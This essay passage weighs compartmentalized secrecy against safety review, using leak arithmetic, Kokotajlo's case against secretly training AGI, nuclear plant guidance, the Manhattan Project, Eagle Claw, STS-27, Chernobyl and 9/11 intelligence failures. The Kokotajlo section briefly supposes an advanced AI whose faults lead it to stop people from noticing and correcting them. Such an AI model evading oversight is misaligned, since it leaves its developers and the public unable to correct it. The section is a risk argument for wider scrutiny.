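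Suppose each person has a probability of 0.001 of leaking in a given year, independently of everyone else, and that anyone who leaks gives away everything they know. A secret known to *n* people then leaks within the year with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Conjecture used this calculation, with a different figure for trustworthiness, to justify its own restrictions. The table compares three ways to run the laboratory, the last of which adds 15 reviewers to the original staff.

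| | Two-fact hazards that someone could see | Chance that a given secret leaks | Chance that all ten leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| Ten sealed compartments | 10% | 9.5% | almost zero |
| Ten compartments and 15 reviewers | 100% | 10.9% | 1.5% |

With the reviewers, someone can again see every hazard, and the risk to each secret rises by less than one and a half percentage points. But a single leaking reviewer exposes all ten secrets, and there is a 1.5% chance that at least one of the 15 reviewers will leak (last column). Without reviewers, the laboratory would lose all ten only through ten separate leaks. A spy would also know whom to approach. If that made each reviewer ten times as likely to leak, the chance of losing all ten secrets would rise to 14%.

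Compartments limit how much leaks, but they don't make a leak less likely. Each of the 1,000 people still knows a secret, so the chance that at least one secret gets out in a year is 63% with or without compartments. On average, the open laboratory would lose 6.3 secrets a year, and the sealed laboratory would lose slightly less than one.

The model overstates the benefit of reviewers by assuming that they know everything. Fifteen people can't absorb the work of a thousand. If each reviewer took in a random fifth of the facts, any one of them would have a 1 in 25 chance of knowing both relevant facts, and the chance that at least one of the 15 did would be 46%. That chance would rise to 99% if each took in half of the facts, and fall to 14% if each took in a tenth. So the benefit depends heavily on how much a reviewer can follow. It also depends on whether she sees the connection between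 the facts. Even when every member had every fact available, 17% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the wrong candidate.

The model likewise overstates how well the open laboratory would spot hazards, since nobody there would know everything either. It probably understates how well the sealed one would, because managers tend to put related work together, so interacting facts are more likely to share a compartment than chance would suggest. It also treats leaks as independent, although one successful phishing campaign could catch many people at once. Finally, it doesn't compare the harm of a missed hazard with that of a stolen secret, so a company that guards a commercial advantage and one that guards instructions for a weapon could accept all of these numbers and still choose differently.

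### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that fifteen reviewers, or even a few dozen, might be far too few. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will build one before 2030, and that it will at first keep the system secret even from most of its own staff.

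He expects the company's leaders to fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. They will be able to keep the number of people who know small because AI systems will be doing much of the research. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know what the latest system can do. A few dozen people will have to work out whether it is trustworthy, and a similarly small group will decide which of their worries to take seriously. Government officials who know about the project will hesitate to consult outside experts, because every expert is another person who could leak.

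Kokotajlo argues that a small group may not be able to rely on correcting its mistakes later, because some faults in an AI system would lead it to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once systems are more capable than their makers and have wide permissions, a single fault of that kind could be catastrophic. He predicts that the most likely result is a system without the goals its makers intended, run by a small group who believe it has them.

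The arithmetic of leaks also applies to catching errors. If each checker independently has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, 30 checkers will catch it 26% of the time and 1,000 will almost certainly catch it. But if the 30 are experts with a 10% chance each, they will catch it 96% of the time. Having more checkers matters less when insiders are much better than outsiders at spotting flaws, and more when insiders share the same blind spots, since 30 people who tend to miss the same flaws will catch few that one of them would not.

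Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify a race that somebody would win by cutting corners. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

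He wants companies to report what their internal systems can do and to publish a safety case, meaning their argument for why the systems don't endanger the public. He does not want them to publish model weights. He thinks staff should be free to criticize the safety case publicly without getting approval, and that at least 10,000 outside researchers should have monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He expects this to bring between 10 and 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for errors. He admits that he is not confident in his own argument, and is even less confident in the proposals.

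His claim about rivals drew the most substantial reply in the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One commenter doubted that American companies spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, competitors would learn new things from a company's published internal results, such as which line of research works, and would find it easier to raise money to pursue it. The commenter thought the disagreement might be mainly about how much publication would speed up competitors.

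Another commenter answered that a rule binding every company would be different from one company opening up alone, and that its effect would depend on whether a company with a long lead would use that lead to work on safety. A further reply raised the worry that if the developers that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety, a transparency rule would pass information from careful companies to reckless ones.

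None of these replies disputes that a few dozen people may miss something. A company could address that without publishing anything by letting more of its own staff examine the system. This would involve fewer people than Kokotajlo wants, but the objection about competitors would be much weaker because the information would stay inside the company unless someone leaked it. Restricting test results to a few dozen people often does little to protect algorithmic secrets, and it may exclude someone who would have found an error.

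### Safety and security at nuclear plants

Operators of nuclear power plants face a similar conflict, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published advice on managing it. IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), often called INSAG-24, distinguishes safety, which is about accidents, from security, which is about theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. Both aim to protect people and the environment from radiation. Often one measure serves both, as when a reactor's containment building holds in radiation and also keeps out attackers. At other times the two conflict. For example, a barrier that slows attackers can also slow the fire brigade.

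Security staff tell only a small group about a plant's defences and weaknesses, while safety staff normally share what goes wrong as widely as they can so that other plants don't repeat it. INSAG-24 recommends being open about most safety information and keeping most security information confidential. This works as long as people can tell the two apart, but some information belongs to both categories. A probabilistic safety analysis, for example, works out how a plant could fail and how likely each failure is. Engineers use it to prevent accidents, but a terrorist could use it to choose a target, so the IAEA advises operators to protect its details.

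INSAG-24 recommends that each site put safety and security under a single management structure, and that specialists in the two fields consult one another continuously. It notes that this takes some effort, because security staff often come from the military or the police, and most other plant staff do not. When the two sides can't find a solution that satisfies both, they should choose whatever minimizes the overall risk to the public. Under that rule, a security officer who wants to withhold information has to show that sharing it would be more dangerous than withholding it, not just that it is sensitive.

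The IAEA's advisers returned to the subject in 2023 with *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which recommends a single integrated culture instead of separate ones for safety and security. It calls openness and confidentiality only "seemingly conflicting", provided that professionals assess how confidential each kind of information needs to be and that it reaches the people who need it. European regulators treat the problem as a current one. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) lists communication, transparency and confidentiality first among the areas where the two fields meet. All of this is advice to operators, and it doesn't show how well they follow it.

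There is some evidence that security itself suffers when people can't raise concerns. After the September 11 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered stricter security at nuclear facilities and then found several violations. In the best-known case, guards were sleeping in a "ready room" while on shift. The NRC blamed most of the weaknesses on a poor safety culture, including complacency and barriers to raising concerns about security. A company that silences its staff to protect its secrets may therefore be slow to learn of failures in its own security.

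The nuclear approach would be harder to apply at an AI developer. A nuclear engineer can report a faulty valve to every plant in the world without mentioning where the guards stand. Documents that matter to both safety and security, such as the safety analysis, are exceptions. This overlap may be much more common at an AI developer, because the people who look for faults study the same designs the company is trying to hide.

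## The Manhattan Project: open discussion inside a closed program

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States between 1942 and 1945, had the same overlap. The physicists who looked for flaws in the bomb were studying what the Army wanted to hide. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, preferred to tell each of them as little as possible about what the others were doing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, persuaded him to let scientists there talk to one another fairly freely as long as the Army controlled what left the site.

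### Groves's policy and his reasons

The civilian committee that took over uranium research in 1940 copied compartmentalization from the armed services before Groves took charge of the project. Civilian officials applied it mainly to research, but the Army extended it to almost everything the project did, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could easily guess the purpose. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. At one factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, officials gave workers a plausible but misleading account of what they were making. Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that staff could refer to uranium only by a code name, under threat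 of imprisonment.

Groves believed each man should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. One reason was security. The other, which would have applied even without spies, was that the policy made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. When he first toured the laboratories, he was horrified at how little the scientists had learned that he could use to build a factory. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he criticized them for working in "a more normal, scientific manner."

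Most histories portrayed Groves as a small-minded bureaucrat, and some of the project's best-known physicists saw him that way. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg explained the policy from Groves's point of view. Groves, he argued, knew the scientists were crucial, but also knew that their work was only one of many things the project needed. Goldberg's *Big Science* (1995) reports that the cost rose from an estimated $133 million to more than $2 billion, and that the project employed over 160,000 people at its peak. Few of them were physicists, which helps explain why a general would want workers to concentrate on their own jobs.

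*Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), a profile of Goldberg's research, reports that Goldberg thought Groves had a genius for organization because he divided an enormous job into manageable pieces and put them back together. It adds that only Groves and his secretary, and not even the president, knew the full scope of the project. That must be an exaggeration, since President Roosevelt directed officials to brief congressional leaders in 1944. But it conveys the principle that the pieces come together in one office, which works only if someone there can recognize which facts belong together.

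Many of the scientists thought the policy slowed them down. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put together the facts showing that the country could produce enough uranium 235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. But his example seems to predate Groves, who took over in the autumn of 1942. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had called a bomb a virtual certainty, given enough effort, by late 1941. James Franck, another physicist, conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy but called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price". Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more "responsible persons" should be free of compartmentalization, an idea close to cross-cleared reviewers.

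The project had a procedure for sharing information between sites. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other and who could share it. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. The agreement allowed an exchange only if it would benefit the work at both places. Taken literally, that test would exclude many warnings, since a warning often helps only the side that receives it. Sharing anything the agreement did not cover required special permission from Groves or his district engineer, so whoever applied had to know already that there was something to ask for.

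### Inside the fence at Los Alamos

The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* by Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), makes the scientists' case that free communication within the laboratory was "indispensable". Designing a bomb required physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to work together on problems they often could not anticipate until they were well into the work. This is the second premise of the argument against compartments, that nobody can say in advance who will need which fact. Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, had been one of Oppenheimer's administrators and was hardly neutral.

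Oppenheimer accepted that open discussion inside the laboratory required tight controls on what got out. Groves at first planned to put the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer was willing, but others he wanted to recruit refused to work under military command. The Army still imposed tight security. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high around the technical area, with alarms, barbed wire and 159 floodlights, and a second fence around the whole community. Censors read everyone's personal mail from December 1943. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the vicinity only in an emergency. The site was remote partly to keep secrets from spreading through the scientists' friends and professional contacts. A private company could not impose these restrictions on its staff.

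Inside the fence, the rules were much looser. By June 1943 Oppenheimer had opened written material to anyone it would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular information. Division leaders could recommend any cleared person for general access, and the library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. There were no rules about conversation, although everyone was supposed to think before speaking.

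The best-known part of the arrangement was a weekly colloquium that began in May 1943 at the suggestion of the physicist Hans Bethe. Two veterans describe it in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*. Group leaders explained what they were working on and what was going wrong, and asked who could help. Ben Diven remembered that people with no connection to the group often came up with an important idea. A leader could describe a problem to a large audience without knowing who might solve it, or even suspecting that a solution existed, and anyone who recognized the problem could come forward. The researcher in the opening example could not do this. The weapons laboratories later added formal peer review.

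Neither veteran gives a particular case, but Richard Feynman describes one in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave decades later. Just before the laboratory opened, when he was a young theorist at Princeton, his boss sent him to Chicago to visit each group and ask about its problems. In one group he suggested a different approach, and within half an hour his host had solved a problem that had taken up three months.

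Groves objected to the colloquium as a major security hazard. Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Oppenheimer replied that it could improve security by helping people better understand why they had to keep quiet. Under their compromise, scientists could attend but technicians could not, and Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy calls the forbidden information "vital to Los Alamos".

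Feynman saw how keeping the technicians in the dark held back their work. The Army had sent clever high-school graduates to run the laboratory's calculating machines and told them nothing about what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months when Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work. In the next three months they finished nine, which was nine times the earlier rate, and they invented better methods and worked nights without supervision. The explanation wasn't the only cause, because Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anybody, and the team had learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, the episode is evidence against Groves's second reason, that compartmentalization kept people focused on their own jobs, because these technicians focused much better once they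 knew what their work was for.

Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943 after about a month. He complained that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". The colloquium began a few weeks later and resolved much of his complaint about secrecy inside the laboratory. But he had also feared that the security rules would prevent effective contact with the project's other sites, and those restrictions remained. Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon, who had run a large industrial research laboratory and had experience that few other available people shared.

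### The danger at Oak Ridge

If Feynman's memory is right, the Army's restrictions on communication between sites nearly led Oak Ridge to build a plant that could have killed its workers. He is almost the only source for the story. The Department of Energy and the National Counterintelligence Center both confirm the restrictions, but neither mentions the episode in its account of the project's security.

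Oak Ridge was separating uranium 235 from ordinary uranium. When an atom of uranium 235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough of the material is close together, this becomes a chain reaction. According to Feynman, senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them didn't know what they were doing at all. The plant had produced only tiny amounts of uranium 235 so far. Its staff were practising the chemistry for a much larger plant, which would hold the purified material in vats.

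Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, noticed a danger at Oak Ridge by chance, while he was there about a different problem. The staff kept making mistakes when they measured how much uranium 235 was in their samples, even though Los Alamos had sent instructions, so Segrè said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but he insisted and eventually went. Walking through the plant, he saw people wheeling a container of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. According to Feynman, the Army took the staff's alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

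The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium 235 a bomb required, perhaps 20 kilograms in Feynman's recollection, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it had not allowed for the water in the solutions, which slows neutrons and makes them much better at splitting uranium 235. A vat of solution could therefore start a chain reaction with a small fraction of that amount, which Feynman puts first at a tenth and then at a hundredth. The reaction could give off enough radiation to kill the people around the vat, though it would not destroy a city.

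Physicists elsewhere on the project knew this well, since much of the work at Chicago was about chain reactions with slow neutrons. The hypothetical laboratory with ten compartments would usually miss this kind of hazard. People at one site knew what water does to neutrons, and people at another knew how they were going to store their solutions. Staff at the office that was supposed to combine this information got a reassuring answer from their calculation because they were unaware that they lacked one fact.

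Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where the material would be concentrated. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much could safely accumulate, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, for instance, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The remedies were fairly simple, such as adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and spacing the boxes out according to certain rules.

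The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the plant's staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman thought people could not follow a set of rules they didn't understand. Oppenheimer had told him which technical people had to be at the meeting, and to say, if they weren't there, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they came. Feynman now used the same warning to demand that the staff be fully informed about how neutrons worked. The colonel went to the window, thought for five minutes and agreed.

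Feynman was probably right that people couldn't reliably follow the safety rules without understanding them. A rule about the distance between boxes is easy to follow in one room, but a foreman who has never heard of neutrons has no reason to think about what is behind the wall. By his own account, Feynman explained fairly basic physics: that too much material together is dangerous, that slow neutrons are more effective than fast ones, and that cadmium absorbs them. He doesn't say that he described the design of the bomb. A sanitized report can fail because it removes the explanation along with the secret, but here it may have been possible to give the explanation and keep most of the secret.

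Once the staff understood the problem, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. A few months later they asked Feynman to check the plans, which were supposed to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous accumulation. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol, hoping to find out what it meant, and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes up and down and told him he was absolutely right. He had found a flaw by accident, and the engineers could recognize it only because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

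Feynman tells all this as comedy, with himself as the lucky hero, and the numbers in the printed talk are not always reliable. For example, it gives 0.004115226337 as the value of 1/273 instead of 1/243. The Army's remark to Segrè, the colonel's five minutes at the window and the lucky finger on the blueprint all depend on Feynman's memory. Isegoria's blog post *Uranium is toxic as well as radioactive* lists eight deaths in plant operations up to the end of 1946, in a passage that appears to come from Groves's memoir. Five people were electrocuted, and the others died from gas, burns and a fall. The absence of deaths from a chain reaction is consistent with Segrè having caught the danger in time, but also with Feynman having exaggerated it.

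### Fuchs and Hall

Two scientists at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the bomb, and neither knew about the other. Klaus Fuchs, who had come with a British mission, passed on detailed information about the weapon. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data on implosion, the technique of using explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates, and on other parts of the design. The Department of Energy considers Hall's material an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it. The project's counterintelligence agents did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945.

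Stricter compartmentalization would probably not have stopped Fuchs. American physicists were already using his theoretical results in the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, so a compartment for the theory of the bomb would almost certainly have included him. Hall's case is less clear, because a young scientist might have had access to much less. Compartments could have reduced what each man learned from colleagues outside his own job. If Fuchs and Hall had worked in different compartments, the Soviet Union might also have lacked a second source to check the first against. As in the hypothetical laboratory, compartments would have done more to limit the amount leaked than to prevent leaks altogether.

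The rest of the project's record supports this. Employees at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories also passed information to Soviet contacts, although Groves's policy applied there in full. The information from Berkeley included details of the process for making plutonium, but the most useful material came from Los Alamos. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, also helped pass on secrets, though he presumably could not attend the colloquium, which was for scientific staff. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage across the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk.

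Fuchs and Hall weaken Oppenheimer's argument that people who understand a secret will guard it better. Understanding may make careless people more careful, although night patrols at Los Alamos still confiscated about thirty unlocked documents a week. But it doesn't deter someone who understands the secret perfectly and thinks another country should have it. Groves didn't believe that vetting could identify all such people. He said in 1965 that if the project had gone through every formality of clearance, it would only just be getting started. He had overruled his own security staff to clear Oppenheimer, who had many Communist friends and relatives, partly because Oppenheimer already knew so much that he would be more dangerous outside the project with a grievance.

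The harm that tighter compartmentalization would have done is harder to estimate, but the summer of 1944 gives some idea. The laboratory discovered then that its plan to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a kind of gun would not work. Groves had already committed more than $500 million to producing plutonium. The only known alternative was implosion, which had received little attention. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around it, and a year later the implosion bomb worked in its first test. Goldberg tells the story to illustrate Groves's determination to finish the bomb as fast as possible. But Los Alamos could presumably move so quickly in part because its scientists already had some idea of one another's work. Under Groves's usual rules, many of them would first have had to be given access to the information, and then learn about implosion from the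 beginning.

Groves said that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that speed was "paramount". Germany, which he thought he was racing, had decided against a full-scale effort at about the time the United States began one. His agents never found any Axis espionage against the project. The Soviet Union, then an ally, did have spies at Los Alamos, and most of the damage they did came after the war.

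## Cases where secrecy stopped a warning, and where wider sharing led to leaks

At Oak Ridge, the missing fact reached the plant in time because one physicist insisted on going there. Most official inquiries examine cases that ended worse. Investigators can question witnesses and read classified files, so their findings are usually a better guide than Feynman's memory to who knew what and how much the outcome was due to secrecy.

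### Operation Eagle Claw

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. On 24 April 1980, with more than 50 hostages still captive, eight US helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* for Desert One, a remote site in Iran where they were to refuel from transport planes and pick up the rescue force. The mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue from there. One crew abandoned their helicopter after a warning about a rotor blade, another turned back in a dust cloud, and a third arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. With five left, the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

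Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway investigated the rescue operation. None of them had taken part in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff published the group's findings, without the classified details, as the *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). The rescue depended on surprise, because the captors could have killed or moved the hostages if they had learned of it. The planners therefore told each unit only the parts of the plan it needed and let as few people as possible know all of it.

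The planners considered asking a few special operations veterans to criticize the plan as it developed, but decided against it to preserve secrecy and reviewed their own work instead. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, heard three briefings without the staff who would normally have scrutinized the plan for them. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a final written plan before the mission, so the chiefs had nothing to study after the briefings.

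Holloway's group recommended a standing panel of perhaps five to seven cleared officers to review such plans. At the leak rate assumed for the hypothetical laboratory, adding seven people would raise the annual risk of a leak by at most 0.7 percentage points. Nobody knows the real rate, but these officers would have had long experience of keeping secrets.

The force never rehearsed the whole operation either. Secrecy was a major reason, but the plan also kept changing and the commander had to have some version ready at short notice. After joint exercises, some transport crews flew straight back to their own base and sent in comments instead of discussing the exercise with the helicopter crews. The final test of refuelling in the desert used only two transports and four helicopters. At Desert One, amid darkness, dust and the noise of dozens of engines, some pilots did not know who was giving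 them orders, and had to ask what authority a man had when he told them to abandon their helicopters. The investigators thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed such problems, but that fixing the confusion at Desert One would not have saved the mission.

The clearest case of compartmentalization stopping a warning is that the pilots didn't know about the dust. The weather team knew that dust could hang in the air over that part of Iran, and the plan's weather annex had a table of how often this happened, by place and month. But to protect secrecy, the weather team had no direct contact with the pilots, so the pilots couldn't question the forecasters. An intelligence officer carried the forecasts to the training sites, and the pilots later said that nobody had told them about the dust.

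Holloway's group thought that a weather officer could have visited the pilots, or stayed with them, with little risk to secrecy. It admitted that they might still not have discussed the dust, and that a meeting would probably not have changed the outcome that night. Pilots who knew about the dust might at least have turned back early enough for a second attempt on another night.

Radio silence may have done more damage. The pilot who turned back in the dust had lost several instruments. He was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One, where the weather was good. The crew of the leading transport plane knew this but did not tell him because of the strict rules on radio use. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known, and his helicopter would have been the sixth. Even then the mission might have failed, because the helicopters had arrived up to 85 minutes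 late and the rescuers needed darkness.

Secrecy does not explain the first helicopter's loss. Its crew followed normal procedure when they abandoned it after a warning of a possible cracked blade spar, but no cracked spar had occurred on that model in 38,216 flying hours. The Air Force let its own related helicopters fly at moderate speed for up to five hours after such a warning. The same warning had come up in training. Holloway's group suggested that the staff of an established assault squadron might have looked into it. This force had no such staff because its pilots came from different units.

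The investigators agreed unanimously that no single decision had caused the failure, and that all their alternatives together could not have guaranteed success. They also concluded that the planners had skipped many useful steps to protect secrecy, and could have taken most of them without endangering it. They wanted "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". *Hostage-rescue mission's weak link*, in the Christian Science Monitor, went further, reporting that secrecy "may well have sabotaged" the raid. *Operation Eagle Claw*, a later study by Radvanyi, an Air Force major, blames "extreme compartmentalization" for many of the problems, but also lists command arrangements and unreliable equipment as recurring causes.

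The claim that looser rules would have been safe is hard to test. Holloway's group knew that the secret had held, and admitted that nobody could say how far the rules could have been relaxed before it leaked. But some people on the edge of the operation had worked out what was coming despite the need-to-know rule, so the mission's safety already depended on their discretion, and they kept quiet. Some of the intelligence officers among them felt that they had been less useful at first because nobody had told them what their work was for.

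Information that bypassed the proper channels could also do harm. An unchecked report about Iranian radar went straight to the helicopter crews and contradicted the intelligence analysts' conclusions. It may have affected how high some pilots chose to fly, and the mission's commander learned of the report only afterwards.

### Space Shuttle mission STS-27

The space shuttle *Atlantis* took off on 2 December 1988 with five astronauts, on a mission for the Department of Defense. NASA's fact page on the flight, *STS-27*, still lists its altitude as classified. In orbit, the crew used a camera to inspect the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They saw white streaks along the right side, where something had apparently damaged hundreds of tiles, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought they were going to die.

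Gibson reported the damage to mission control. On an ordinary flight the crew could have sent down normal television pictures, but because this mission was classified, they had to use an encrypted link, which was so slow that the images arrived in poor quality. According to AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018), the flight controllers decided from the grainy images that the damage was not severe and that poor light had misled the crew. They told the astronauts the damage looked no worse than on earlier flights.

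*Atlantis* landed safely four days after launch. Engineers counted more than 700 damaged tiles. One tile was missing, but it happened to have covered a thick metal plate for an antenna, which probably kept the heat from burning through. NASA's later review traced the damage to insulation that had broken off the nose of a booster rocket. The review dealt mainly with the debris, so most of what is known about the exchange between crew and ground comes from the astronauts, who were furious about it.

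The rule about pictures explains why the controllers had bad images, but not why they trusted those images over five people who could see the damage. Blurred images should have left them unsure. NASA also discounted a warning about a heat shield when no secrecy rule applied. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* struck a wing during an unclassified science mission. Engineers wanted better images, but managers did not pursue them. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

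A better channel might not have saved *Atlantis* if the damage had been fatal, because the crew could not repair the tiles. But the controllers did not believe there was a problem, so they could not consider their options. A sanitized report carries a similar risk. If the recipient does not know what the sender had to leave out, a serious fault can look minor.

### The RBMK reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design cooled by water. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. Under some conditions, more power therefore made more steam, which raised the power further.

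Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods that absorbed neutrons. Most of these rods had a length of graphite attached below them, and when a rod was fully raised, a column of water sat below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out this water, which had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction at the bottom of the core could briefly speed up. In an emergency shutdown, or "scram", many rods would do this at once, which engineers call a positive scram. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

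In 1975, a fuel channel broke at an RBMK reactor in Leningrad, the same type as Chernobyl's, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But in 1976, members of a ministry commission understood that the design was at fault, according to a 1991 Soviet investigation reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Specialists called for an additional, faster shutdown system, which the plants got only after 1986. The investigators say those in charge of running the other RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

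Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that new regulations after the Leningrad accident required operators to shut the reactor down if the reserve of control rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. Dyatlov says staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed. They did not know that a low reserve also made the reactor more likely to run out of control.

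Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident, so he had reason to stress what nobody had told him, but the IAEA agrees with him on this point. The operators let the reserve fall below 15 during a test and probably did not know its value at the critical time. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The Soviet plants had received safety rules without the physics behind them, much as the colonel at Oak Ridge had wanted for his staff.

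The warning got further in 1983, when start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at the reactor that later exploded revealed the positive scram. The chief designer informed every RBMK plant and said he would change the rods and limit how many could be fully raised. The project's scientific managers warned that more analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. But nobody changed the design before 1986 or put the limit into the operating instructions. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Compartmentalization did not stop this warning, since it had reached the organizations that ran the plants.

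In the early hours of 26 April 1986, almost all of the Chernobyl reactor's control rods were fully raised. When the operators triggered a shutdown, its power surged. The IAEA thinks a decisive factor was probably the "positive scram" effect, in which lowering the rods initially increased reactivity. About 30 people died within months, and many more were exposed to radiation.

Poor exchange of safety information is only one of nine broader problems that the IAEA lists. Others include unsafe design features, weak regulation and operators who changed the test procedure on the spot. The IAEA blames the Chernobyl staff's ignorance of the Leningrad accident on poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants, and does not mention a secrecy rule. Soviet secrecy may still have contributed. The ministry responsible for the reactor design also made nuclear weapons, and until 1984 it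 included the committee that supervised nuclear safety. But calling a design flaw a manufacturing defect also protected the designers from blame, and an organization without military secrets could have done the same. The result resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, along with some deliberate concealment.

Soviet experts also kept the flaw from outsiders after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and did not mention the problem with the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible. But some foreign analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the published data, so they looked for another cause and proposed the positive scram. Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987. The IAEA's advisers had to withdraw much of the blame they had placed on the operators.

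### American intelligence before and after 2001

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reported in 2004, did more than any other inquiry to turn the American government against need-to-know. Much of its evidence concerned two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA tracked them to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. It learned that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It put neither man on the watchlist, and the commission found no evidence that the FBI received this information at the time.

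In June 2001 a CIA analyst met FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. The analyst knew about the visa, but nobody asked him about it and he did not bring it up. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

The FBI did not learn until late August that Mihdhar was in the country. One of its analysts then ruled that the experienced criminal investigators on the *Cole* case could not join the search. She was trying to obey "the wall", rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. Their main purpose was to prevent prosecutors from misusing intelligence surveillance, not to keep secrets from spies. The commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, and that the investigators could have helped. The search went to an agent who was new to counterterrorism.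 On 11 September both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The commission objected that need-to-know assumes somebody can foresee who will need the information, and that agencies penalized people for disclosing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted to replace need-to-know with a culture of "need-to-share". It did not claim that better sharing would certainly have stopped the attacks. It thought the most important failure was one of imagination, and it also criticized policy, capabilities and management.

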